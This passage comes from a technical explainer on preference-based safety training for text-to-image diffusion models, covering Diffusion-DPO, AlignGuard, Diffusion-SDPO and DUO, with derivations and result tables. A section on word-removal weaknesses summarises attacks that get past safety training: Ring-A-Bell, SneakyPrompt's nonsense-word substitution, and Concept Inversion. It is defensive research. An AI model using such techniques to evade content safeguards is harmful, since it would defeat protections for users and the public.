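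The optimal model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$. For example, a reference model might answer a prompt with a nude image 20% of the time and a clothed one 80% of the time. If the reward is 0 for nude and 1 for clothed, the optimal model produces the nude image 8.4% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 0.5% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$. The rate never reaches zero, because the exponential of a finite reward is always positive. A smaller $\beta$ gives more reward but, according to the textbook, also reduces variety and makes training less stable.

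### Removing the reward model

Nobody can compute $p^*$ directly, because $Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible image. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by turning the solution around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(c, x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

A high reward thus corresponds to an image that the optimal model produces more often than the reference model does. When this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, the term with $Z(c)$ appears in both rewards, because both images have the same prompt, and it cancels. DPO then replaces the unknown $p^*$ with the model in training, $p_\theta$, and adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

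$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right)\right]$$

The average runs over the pairs in the dataset. Training needs no reward model or fresh samples. In tests on language models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO worked at least as well as existing methods, including RLHF, for sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

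### From likelihood to denoising error

The DPO loss requires the probability that the model assigns to a given output. For a language model, this is easy to compute as the product of the probabilities of successive words. But a diffusion model can produce the same finished image $x_0$ through countless sequences of noisy images $x_T, \dots, x_1$, and the image's probability is a sum over all of them, which is impractical to compute. Wallace and colleagues, who introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023, replaced this probability with a quantity that ordinary diffusion training already computes.

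They began by applying the reward and the penalty to the whole denoising path instead of the finished image. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Both models start from the same pure noise, so the logarithm of their ratio is a simple sum:

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

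A preference dataset contains finished images but not the paths by which the model would have generated them, and those paths are hard to sample. Diffusion-DPO therefore starts from the finished image and adds noise to it, using the same formula as in pretraining.

Evaluating all the steps for two images and two models would still take too much computation, so Diffusion-DPO draws one step $t$ at random and multiplies its term by $T$. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, the average of these single-step losses is an upper bound on the loss for the full sum, by Jensen's inequality, and training lowers this bound.

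What remains is the probability of a single step. Each step follows a Gaussian distribution, whose log-probability falls with the squared distance from its mean. The model computes this mean from its noise estimate, so the distance becomes the familiar squared error of the noise estimate. A low error on noisy versions of an image stands in for a high probability of the image. Write $e_\theta^w$ and $e_\theta^l$ for the errors of the model in training on the preferred and the rejected image:

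$$e_\theta^w = \lVert \epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w, t, c) \rVert^2, \qquad e_\theta^l = \lVert \epsilon^l - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^l, t, c) \rVert^2$$

With $e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w$ and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l$ for the errors of the reference model, the final loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta T \omega_t \big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

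where $\omega_t$ is a weight for step $t$. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, apply the same loss to pairs of safe and unsafe images.

Each training step adds noise to both images of a pair. The model in training and the reference model each estimate the noise in both images, which gives four estimates. The step then updates only the model in training. The loss decreases when this model's error, relative to the reference model's, falls on the preferred image and rises on the rejected one.

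The weakest step in this derivation is using added noise in place of the model's own paths. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inversion-DPO* that this introduces large errors. They instead run a deterministic version of the sampler backwards from each image to recover a path that could have produced it, and they report that training converges more than twice as fast. However, their method is also approximate, because it assumes that the noise estimates at neighbouring steps are almost equal.

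### A worked example

Suppose the effective $\beta$, which is the product $\beta T \omega_t$, is 40, and the reference model's error, averaged over the elements of the latent, is 0.12 on each image. Training starts from the reference model, so at first the bracket in the loss is zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$.

Now let the error on the preferred image fall to 0.10 and the error on the rejected image rise to 0.15. The bracket becomes

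$$(0.10 - 0.12) - (0.15 - 0.12) = -0.05,$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(40 \times 0.05) = -\log\sigma(2) = 0.127$. Other pairs of errors produce exactly the same loss:

| State of the model | Error on preferred image | Error on rejected image | Bracket | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Better on preferred, worse on rejected | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.127 |
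| Better on preferred, unchanged on rejected | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.127 |
| Worse on both | 0.14 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.127 |

In the last row, the model's error on the preferred image has risen, yet the loss has fallen just as far. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in error, so a model can lower it by getting much worse at the rejected image and slightly worse at the preferred one. In safety training, a higher error on the rejected image is desirable because that image is unsafe, but a higher error on the preferred image means the model is also becoming less able to generate the safe image.

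*SP^2DPO* (2026) explains that, in DPO in general, $\beta$ scales the gap and so controls how far training moves the model from the reference. In this example, with an effective $\beta$ of 4, a gap of 0.05 would lower the loss only to 0.598, and training would continue to widen the gap. With an effective $\beta$ of 400, the same gap would lower the loss practically to zero, and training on this pair would almost stop. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the model close to the reference, consistent with its role as the penalty for moving away.

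The slowdown occurs because the logistic function weights each pair's contribution to the update. With an effective $\beta$ of 40, this weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 when the gap reaches 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly or ranks correctly by only a small margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without this weighting could make language models degenerate.

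### The original experiment

Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) 1.0, a larger successor to the Stable Diffusion models discussed so far, on Pick-a-Pic. In this public dataset, users chose between two images for the same prompt. According to *ToPO* (2026), about 12% of the comparisons were ties, and removing them leaves 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts. The labels recorded which image a user liked better, not which one was safer.

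The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model produced more appealing images that fitted their prompts better than those of the original SDXL, even when a second model refined the original's pictures. Wallace and colleagues also tried pairs labelled by an AI system, which worked about as well as pairs labelled by people. This suggests that developers can build large datasets for safety training without asking people to look at each pair.

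Later measurements broadly agree, though the gains on SDXL are modest. In *ToPO*'s comparison on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diffusion-DPO raised all five automatic scores for both SDXL and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### When both errors rise

The case in the last row of the worked example occurs in practice. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, tracked the errors on both images while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The gap between them widened as intended, but both errors tended to rise. Automatic quality scores improved early in training and then levelled off or declined, and long training produced oversaturated colours and odd textures.

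*PrefPI* (2026), which uses repeated rounds of Diffusion-DPO as a baseline, addresses the same problem with a safeguard that stops the error on rejected samples from growing indefinitely. The problem also affects DPO more generally, not just when it is applied to denoising errors. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) studies "likelihood displacement", in which the chosen and rejected responses both become less probable. It proposes replacing the KL penalty with a different measure of distance, and reports that this reduces the effect in experiments.

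Fu and colleagues keep the loss but weaken the push away from the rejected image whenever that push would harm the preferred one. Let $L^w$ and $L^l$ be the model's errors on the two images, each relative to the reference model. An update with step size $\eta$ reduces $L^w$ and increases $L^l$, with a factor $\lambda$ on the second part:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\big(\nabla L^w - \lambda\, \nabla L^l\big)$$

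For a small step, the resulting change in the error on the preferred image is approximately

$$\Delta L^w \approx -\eta\,\big(\lVert \nabla L^w \rVert^2 - \lambda\, \nabla L^w \cdot \nabla L^l\big)$$

If the dot product of the two gradients is zero or negative, the push away from the rejected image does no harm. If it is positive, changes that raise the error on the rejected image also tend to raise the error on the preferred one. The error on the preferred image then stays level or falls only if

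$$\lambda \le \frac{\lVert \nabla L^w \rVert^2}{\nabla L^w \cdot \nabla L^l}$$

Computing these gradients for all the weights of a large network is slow. Fu and colleagues use the gradients with respect to the network's output instead, written $g^w$ and $g^l$. These are simply the differences between the estimated and the true noise, which training has already computed. To allow for the mismatch, they tighten the limit by a safety margin $\mu$ between 0 and 1:

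$$\lambda_{\mathrm{safe}} = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\lVert g^w \rVert^2}{g^w \cdot g^l}$$

The program keeps the factor between 0 and 1, and sets it to 1 when the dot product is not positive. For example, if $\lVert g^w \rVert^2$ is 0.10 and the dot product is 0.05, then $\mu = 0.9$ gives a factor of $0.1 \times 0.10 / 0.05 = 0.2$, so the rejected image contributes a fifth as much to the update as it usually would. Fu and colleagues chose this value of $\mu$ for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With $\mu = 0.6$, their value for SDXL, the rejected image contributes four fifths as much as usual.

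The mathematical guarantee holds only for small steps and the full gradients. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens where the loss has high curvature, and that the shortcut through the output can be inaccurate. With the shortcut, $\mu$ has to be chosen to compensate for the error.

Each model was trained on Pick-a-Pic for 2,000 steps, and the results were compared using automatic scores including PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward. These three are networks trained on human choices to predict how much people would like an image, and higher scores are better. Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest alternative, continues ordinary diffusion training on the preferred images and ignores the rejected ones.

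| Model | Training | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | −0.047 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 0.662 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 0.171 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-SDPO | 0.2174 | 0.2827 | 0.621 |
| SDXL | None | 0.2290 | 0.2900 | 0.905 |
| SDXL | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2228 | 0.2883 | 0.853 |
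| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 0.2288 | 0.2927 | 1.016 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-SDPO | 0.2308 | 0.2938 | 1.033 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding the safeguard roughly doubles the PickScore gain over the untrained model. Images from Diffusion-SDPO beat those from Diffusion-DPO in 68% of comparisons, averaged over five automatic judges. The gains on SDXL are much smaller. On Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, Diffusion-DPO barely changed the score on a prompt-following test (from 83.72 to 83.78), while the safeguarded version reached 84.84.

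Supervised fine-tuning beats Diffusion-DPO on all three scores and roughly matches Diffusion-SDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it makes SDXL worse. A likely explanation is that the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic are better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce but no better than what SDXL produces. If so, SDXL can learn from the comparison within each pair but not from copying the preferred image.

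All these scores come from networks rather than people, and none measures safety. PickScore is not an independent measure, because its makers trained it on Pick-a-Pic choices too.

The safeguard adds almost no training time: a step took 184 seconds instead of 183. With exact gradients, a step took 314 seconds and the scores were nearly the same. Fu and colleagues also tried a constant factor, which weakens the push from the rejected image by the same amount throughout training. This alone gave about two thirds of the improvement over Diffusion-DPO in PickScore and HPS v2 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Much of the damage therefore comes from pushing too hard against the rejected images, and a developer can avoid much of it with a constant factor.

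## How are preference pairs built to suppress unsafe images?

The pairs in Pick-a-Pic reflect users' tastes, so safety training needs different pairs that contrast a safe image with an unsafe one. In *SafetyDPO*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated such pairs automatically and trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on them. The conference version, *AlignGuard* (2025), renames the method to match its title and includes further experiments.

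### Making the pairs

AlignGuard starts from 723 unsafe concepts, such as "homicide" and "nude", which fall into the same seven categories as the I2P prompts. For each concept, the procedure has four steps.

1. A language model, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, writes an unsafe prompt $p^U$. This is a caption of at most 15 words that contains the concept and describes an offensive, violent or sexual scene.
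2. The language model rewrites the caption as a safe prompt $p^S$ that no longer refers to the concept.
3. The image model that is due for training draws a picture for each prompt, $x^U$ and $x^S$.
4. The dataset records $x^S$ as the preferred image.

The resulting dataset, CoProV2, has 23,690 pairs of prompts. Liu and colleagues used 15,690 for training and kept 8,000 for testing. Nobody had to label the images, because each image's label comes from the prompt that produced it.

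The two prompts are meant to differ as little as possible. For example, the harmless prompt might describe people in a kitchen with knives, and the unsafe one might describe the same scene with one person threatening another with a knife. If the resulting pictures differ only in the threat, the model can lower its loss only by responding to it. If they also differ in setting, colour or style, the model may learn to avoid those features instead.

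The instructions to the language model don't quite match this aim. They call for a "very positive statement" and allow the rewrite to be the opposite of the original. For the prompt "Angry workers fighting police on the street", an acceptable rewrite could show workers and police celebrating together, which removes the violence but also changes the mood and the action.

Many of the supposedly unsafe pictures may also be harmless. CoProV2 replaced an older set of prompts, CoPro, because Q16 and NudeNet classified only 23% of the pictures from CoPro's unsafe prompts as inappropriate. The new prompts raised this share to 43%, compared with 36% for I2P. The classifiers surely missed some unsafe pictures among the other 57%, but many pairs probably still contain two harmless pictures, which teaches the model only to prefer the more cheerful one. Liu and colleagues do not describe any step that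 removes these pairs.

### Two uses for each pair

Write $L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^w, x^l, c)$ for the Diffusion-DPO loss on a preferred image, a rejected image and a prompt. AlignGuard applies it twice to each pair of pictures:

$$L_{\mathrm{align}} = L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^U), \qquad L_{\mathrm{con}} = L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^S)$$

Training minimises the sum of the two terms. Both terms use the safe image as the preferred one and the unsafe image as the rejected one, and they differ only in the prompt.

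The term $L_{\mathrm{align}}$ trains the model to draw the harmless kitchen scene when a user asks for the threat with the knife. But this rewards the model for drawing something the prompt did not ask for, and it could learn to do the same with other prompts. The term $L_{\mathrm{con}}$ counteracts this by rewarding the safe picture under the safe prompt, which it matches, so the model has to keep following harmless requests.

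When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 without $L_{\mathrm{con}}$, CLIPScore on COCO captions fell from 32.32 to 30.78 and FID rose from 70.96 to 74.82, both worse, as expected. Although $L_{\mathrm{con}}$ is meant to protect quality, removing it also raised the inappropriate probability (IP) from 0.07 to 0.16, possibly because $L_{\mathrm{con}}$ rejects the unsafe picture a second time, under a prompt that shares many words with the unsafe one.

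Every safe prompt in CoProV2 is a rewrite of an unsafe one, so neither term includes prompts on unrelated subjects, such as landscapes or food. To protect those subjects, AlignGuard relies on the DPO penalty for moving away from the reference model and on the small size of the trained update.

### One expert for each category

Liu and colleagues found that performance fell as they added concepts, so they trained a separate LoRA, called a safety expert, for each of seven categories. Each LoRA has rank 4, and the rank limits how many independent directions its correction to the original weights can use. Training each expert took 2,000 steps, or about 2 hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 18 hours for SDXL on one professional graphics card.

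A model with seven LoRAs loaded at once tends to work badly because their corrections interfere. Liu and colleagues devised an algorithm called Co-Merge to combine the experts into a single LoRA of the original size. All the experts have the same structure, so neuron number $j$ in one expert has a counterpart at the same position in every other. Co-Merge decides position by position which expert's neuron to keep:

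1. It draws $K$ unsafe prompts from the training set, spread equally over the categories. The standard value of $K$ is 100.
2. It loads one expert at a time into the image model, runs every prompt, and records how strongly each neuron responds, ignoring the sign of the response.
3. For each prompt and each position, it finds the expert with the strongest response and adds one to that expert's count.
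4. For each position, it copies the neuron of the expert with the highest count into the merged LoRA.

Suppose $K$ is 10. At one position, the violence expert responds most strongly to six prompts, the sexual expert to three and the hate expert to one. The merged LoRA uses only the violence expert's neuron at that position.

The number of prompts hardly matters. With $K = 10$, IP was 0.08 instead of 0.07, and CLIPScore was slightly better. Other ways of merging did worse. A weighted sum of the experts ruined the model's images (FID 179.60, CLIPScore 4.80). TIES, an established merging method that resolves conflicts between the weights, reached an IP of 0.09 but lowered CLIPScore to 28.85. A developer can add the merged LoRA to the original weights, so the model generates images as fast as before.

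The table shows IP on the CoProV2 test prompts for some of the single experts and for the combined versions.

| LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Violence | Self-harm | Sexual | Average of all seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Hate expert | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Violence expert | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Self-harm expert | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
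| Sexual expert | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| One LoRA trained on everything | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Seven experts, Co-Merge | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

(Liu and colleagues print 0.16 as the average for the LoRA trained on everything, but their seven category values average 0.20.)

Merging clearly helped, but it is uncertain why. Liu and colleagues argue that each expert stores knowledge of its own category in different neurons, and that Co-Merge collects the best of each. But the single experts do not look very specialised, since the hate expert beat the category's own expert in five of the other six categories, including self-harm and sexual content. Liu and colleagues attribute such results to visual features shared across categories, such as blood.

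Another possibility is that Co-Merge makes the correction stronger, since it picks the neurons that respond most. Stronger corrections do reduce IP. When Liu and colleagues raised the LoRA rank from 4 to 8, IP fell from 0.07 to 0.03, while FID rose from 70.96 to 73.42. They do not report testing a single LoRA at greater strength, which would help separate the two explanations.

### Results on Stable Diffusion

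Liu and colleagues tested AlignGuard on the 8,000 held-out CoProV2 prompts, on I2P, and on Unsafe Diffusion, a set of 932 human-written unsafe prompts. They measured FID and CLIPScore with 3,000 COCO captions. They compared AlignGuard with SLD, ESD-u and Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which calculates new cross-attention weights with a formula instead of training them.

| Model | Method | IP, CoProV2 | IP, I2P | IP, Unsafe Diffusion | CLIPScore | FID |
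|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 33.52 | 69.77 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SLD | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 32.24 | 71.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ESD-u | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 29.61 | 72.98 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | UCE | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 32.01 | 72.01 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AlignGuard | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 32.32 | 70.96 |
| SDXL | None | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 35.60 | 68.90 |
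| SDXL | AlignGuard | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 34.67 | 75.20 |

AlignGuard had the lowest IP on all three sets of prompts, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it came closest to the original model's FID. It also beat ESD-u under four kinds of adversarial attack. On SDXL, it reduced unsafe images by a similar amount, but FID worsened by 6.3 points, compared with 1.2 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In their text, Liu and colleagues report an IP of 0.08 on I2P, apparently for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their table lists 0.11 for that model and 0.08 for SDXL, so they probably copied the number from the wrong row. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation*, later measured about 13% for AlignGuard on I2P, which is closer to the table's 0.11.

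The lowest IP, 0.07 on CoProV2, is close to the limit of what the classifiers can measure, since the IP for ordinary COCO captions is 0.06. The same language model also wrote both these prompts and the training prompts, and they cover the same concepts. IP fell by 86% on CoProV2, compared with 69% on both I2P and Unsafe Diffusion.

AlignGuard's effectiveness seems to depend more on how prompts are worded than on which concepts they cover. On CoProV2-OOD, a set of 8,000 further prompts about 200 concepts absent from CoProV2, it reduced IP from 0.41 to 0.06, or by 85%. If these prompts were written in the same way as those in CoProV2, AlignGuard works almost as well on new concepts as on familiar ones. It is less effective on prompts written by people.

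The comparison with the other methods is uneven because AlignGuard learned from 15,690 pairs of full prompts and pictures covering all 723 concepts, while the others received only seven category names, such as "hate" and "violence". Liu and colleagues used the short list because the other methods performed badly with the full one, and the results support this for two of the three. With all 723 concepts, UCE's IP on CoProV2 fell to 0.02, but its CLIPScore fell to 3.06, so its pictures had little to do with their prompts. ESD-u reached an IP of 0.10 with a CLIPScore of 19.01.

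SLD did not collapse, although Liu and colleagues write that all the baselines did. Its scores with 723 concepts were almost the same as with seven names (IP 0.28 and CLIPScore 32.49). The experiment therefore shows that AlignGuard can use a long list of concepts that makes ESD-u and UCE collapse, but not whether preference training is better than erasure when both have the same information.

In a small study, 23 volunteers judged images from 35 unsafe and 35 safe prompts, and their ratings were consistent with the automatic scores. They rated AlignGuard's images as safer than those of the other methods and as more faithful to the safe prompts. On the safe prompts, they also slightly preferred AlignGuard's images to the original model's, perhaps because safe images tend to be more attractive.

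### Does more data help?

Liu and colleagues also trained AlignGuard on parts of CoProV2 and concluded that it benefits from large datasets.

| Share of the training data | IP | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 72.87 | 27.30 |
| 25% | 0.16 | 71.91 | 27.34 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 72.76 | 27.20 |
| 100% | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

Increasing the data from 10% to 50% barely changed IP, but doubling it from 50% to 100% cut IP by more than half. CLIPScore follows the same pattern, with a five-point jump at the last step. The extra data might have caused these sudden changes, but the full-data run may also have differed in some other way.

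Liu and colleagues may have used a single LoRA for some of their smaller tests and the merged experts for the main result. In their test of the DPO parameter $\beta$, the default value of 5,000 should reproduce the main result, which has IPs of 0.07, 0.11 and 0.16 on the three sets of prompts. *AlignGuard* instead lists 0.16, 0.16 and 0.23, close to what a single LoRA achieves without Co-Merge. If the tests did differ in this way, part of the improvement that they attribute to more data would come from merging.

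### A safe substitute or a refusal?

Language models usually refuse harmful requests. An image model trained with AlignGuard instead draws a safe picture that resembles the unsafe one. To test whether an image model could learn to refuse, Liu and colleagues tried replacing the preferred picture with a completely black frame and with the unsafe picture with a warning sign on top.

| Preferred image for an unsafe prompt | IP | FID | CLIPScore |
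|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 0.21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| Warning sign | 0.16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Paired safe image | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The black frame was the worst choice on all three measures. A model that answered every unsafe prompt with a black frame would presumably have an IP near zero, because the classifiers would find nothing to flag. The score of 0.21 therefore means the model did not learn to refuse reliably, not that refusing is a worse policy. A black frame differs from an unsafe picture in every respect, so the pair does not show which part of the picture was wrong. The poor FID suggests the training also damaged ordinary images.

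The case against the warning sign is weaker. The sign did slightly better than the paired safe image on FID and CLIPScore. Its IP may be higher partly because the preferred image still shows the unsafe picture wherever the sign doesn't cover it. And if Liu and colleagues tested the warning sign with a single LoRA, its IP should be compared with the 0.16 from the $\beta$ test, which is the same score.

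Refusal has a precedent in image generation. Stable Diffusion's original safety filter returns a black image when it detects explicit content (Boykis, 2022). But the filter only replaces the finished picture, so the model itself never has to learn to draw a black one.

Developers of language models have meanwhile begun to move away from plain refusals. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5. They argue that refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's intention from the wording of the request. In one of their examples, the older model o3 gave technical details about igniting fireworks material when the question sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same details.

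The new training judges the answer instead. Each answer receives a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A dangerous answer with $s = 0$ receives no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but receives little reward because it is hardly helpful. The model receives more for giving the harmless part of the information or suggesting an alternative. In OpenAI's own controlled tests, this approach made answers safer when a request's purpose could be harmless or harmful, and left them about as safe as before when the request was openly malicious.

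Like this approach, AlignGuard offers the user something safe and related. But a language model can explain what it has left out, while a picture has no obvious place for an explanation. Under OpenAI's method, the model still openly refuses requests that have no safe answer and briefly says why. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a more recent method for language models, also keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. Someone who asks AlignGuard for a battle scene may receive a peaceful crowd, with no indication that the model changed the request on purpose.

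### How similar should the two images be?

AlignGuard's good results with paired safe images suggest that the two sides of a pair should be as similar as possible. For a language model, however, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO for safety was particularly effective when the good and bad responses were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space, meaning almost unrelated in content. The two findings may be compatible. A language model can refuse in the same few words every time, so it mainly has to learn when to refuse, whereas AlignGuard's image model has to learn which details of a scene to change.

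Ruan and colleagues think the two pictures in each AlignGuard pair are not similar enough. When a language model changes "nude woman" to "woman", the image model generates a new picture, which may differ in pose, background and quality. Training on such pairs can teach the model to associate safety with poor quality or with ignoring the prompt. Ruan and colleagues instead use SDXL to redraw the unsafe picture under the safe prompt, keeping the background, composition and style. They made 8,265 pairs this way and added 2,495 pairs of harmless pictures from Pick-a-Pic so that the model would also learn about quality.

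They also changed the rule for choosing the preferred image. In AlignGuard, the safe picture always wins. Ruan and colleagues give each picture a quality score $R$ and a safety cost $C$, which is higher for more harmful pictures, and prefer the one with the higher value of

$$R_\lambda = R - \lambda C$$

With $\lambda$ set to 0.15, one extra point of quality outweighs up to 6.7 points of safety cost. An unsafe picture can therefore win if its quality is much higher than that of its safe counterpart. The motivating example is Giorgione's *Sleeping Venus*, a painting of a nude goddess. A model trained only for safety might respond to a request for it with a poor picture that ignores the prompt. With a very large $\lambda$, quality no longer counts and the rule matches AlignGuard's.

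Other researchers make pairs by editing images or check the prompts more strictly. *SafetyPairs* (2025) starts from a real unsafe photograph and uses an editing model to remove only the offending detail, such as blood or a weapon. It always edits from unsafe to safe because an unsafe picture usually has a single feature that makes it unsafe, while a safe picture could become unsafe in many ways. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses pairs of prompts to steer a model during generation, and discards a pair if the rewritten prompt is still unsafe or changes the main content of the scene. The same check would remove some of the doubtful pairs from CoProV2.

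Pairs may not be necessary. *GuardPaint* (2026) trains a model to repaint unsafe parts of images using KTO and BCO, two relatives of DPO. Both need only single images labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and an automatic checker can supply the labels. The argument for them is that DPO requires two images for every prompt and either people or an expensive model to compare them. AlignGuard skips this comparison by assuming that the rewritten prompt always gives the safer image, but it therefore cannot detect when both images are harmless.

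## Can preference training remove the unsafe image itself, whatever the prompt?

ESD and SDD change how a model responds to a concept's name, and AlignGuard trains it on pairs of full prompts. All three tie the removal to words, but a user can describe the same picture in many ways. Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO) tries to avoid this weakness by training on pictures alone. Later work adapts the idea to faster image generators or limits the change to the unsafe part of a picture.

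### Why removing words is not enough

Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, point out that a model trained to ignore "nudity" may still respond to "naked", "erotic" or "sexual". Nobody can list every such word in advance. They argue that prompt-based training makes a model act as if it could not understand the request, but leaves it able to generate the unsafe image.

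Several attacks exploit this gap automatically. Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts whose text vectors lie close to those of an unsafe prompt. SneakyPrompt replaces blocked words with near-nonsense that has a similar effect, so "a naked man riding a bike" becomes "a grponypui man riding a bike". Neither needs access to the image model's weights, but Concept Inversion does. It starts from unsafe pictures and invents a word that no list of forbidden words could include, then trains that word's vector until the safety-trained model draws similar pictures in response to it.

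*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) classifies ESD as prompt-based and DUO as image-level. The random starting noise also affects the image, however. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that standard methods left the concept they were meant to remove in nearly 1,000 of 4,000 images, without any adversarial text. It attributes these failures to the starting noise, because what the model learns from some noise samples does not carry over to all the others.

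### How DUO makes its pairs

DUO pairs each unsafe picture with a safe version that keeps everything except the nudity. If the model were only trained to be worse at denoising the unsafe picture, it could also lose harmless content, such as the woman and the forest in a photograph of a nude woman in a forest.

DUO uses SDEdit to edit the unsafe picture itself, whereas AlignGuard generates a new picture from a rewritten prompt. To remove nudity, Park and colleagues generated a picture from the prompt "naked" and added noise up to 75% of the way through the noise schedule, which destroys the details but keeps the coarse layout. They then denoised the picture with the prompt "dressed" and the negative prompt "naked". If NudeNet found no nudity in the first picture, or some in the second, they generated the picture again. This check removes pairs of two harmless pictures, which probably weaken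 AlignGuard's dataset.

They made 256 pairs for nudity and 256 for violence, and divided the violence pairs into blood, suffering, guns and horror. For nudity, adding pairs improved the results up to about 64 pairs and made little difference beyond that.

Prompt wording still affects DUO through the images it trains on. All the nude images were generated from a single word, and three of the four violence prompts began with "a man". The training can remove only what these images share with other unsafe images.

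### A loss without a prompt

DUO applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to the safe picture $x^S$ and the unsafe picture $x^U$, with no prompt in the noise estimates, and adds a second term:

$$L_{\mathrm{DUO}} = L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^S, x^U) + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_T) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T) \rVert^2$$

The added term makes the model's noise estimate for pure noise $x_T$ match the reference model's. Park and colleagues found that the DPO penalty alone did not protect other images well enough. They apply the added term only to pure noise because $x_T$ contains no trace of the unsafe picture, so the term should not interfere with removing that picture. When they left the term out and used a small $\beta$, pictures generated from ordinary COCO captions became unrecognisable.

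DUO trains a rank-32 LoRA and leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged because they bring in the prompt. A single LoRA did not remove violence well, so Park and colleagues trained one for each of the four violence subconcepts and merged them.

### What DUO achieved in 2024

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, already an old model in 2024. Park and colleagues measured a "defence success rate", the share of images in which an automatic judge detects no unsafe content. For nudity, DUO reached nearly 90% against the Ring-A-Bell, SneakyPrompt and Concept Inversion attacks, while the prompt-based methods were easy to circumvent. Park and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 500 against attackers without access to the weights and 250 against those with it.

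Ordinary images changed little. With a $\beta$ of 250, FID on 30,000 COCO captions was 13.59, compared with 13.52 for the original model, and CLIPScore fell from 30.95 to 30.84. (The published CLIPScore for a $\beta$ of 500 is 19.88, probably a misprint, because that setting keeps the model closer to the original.)

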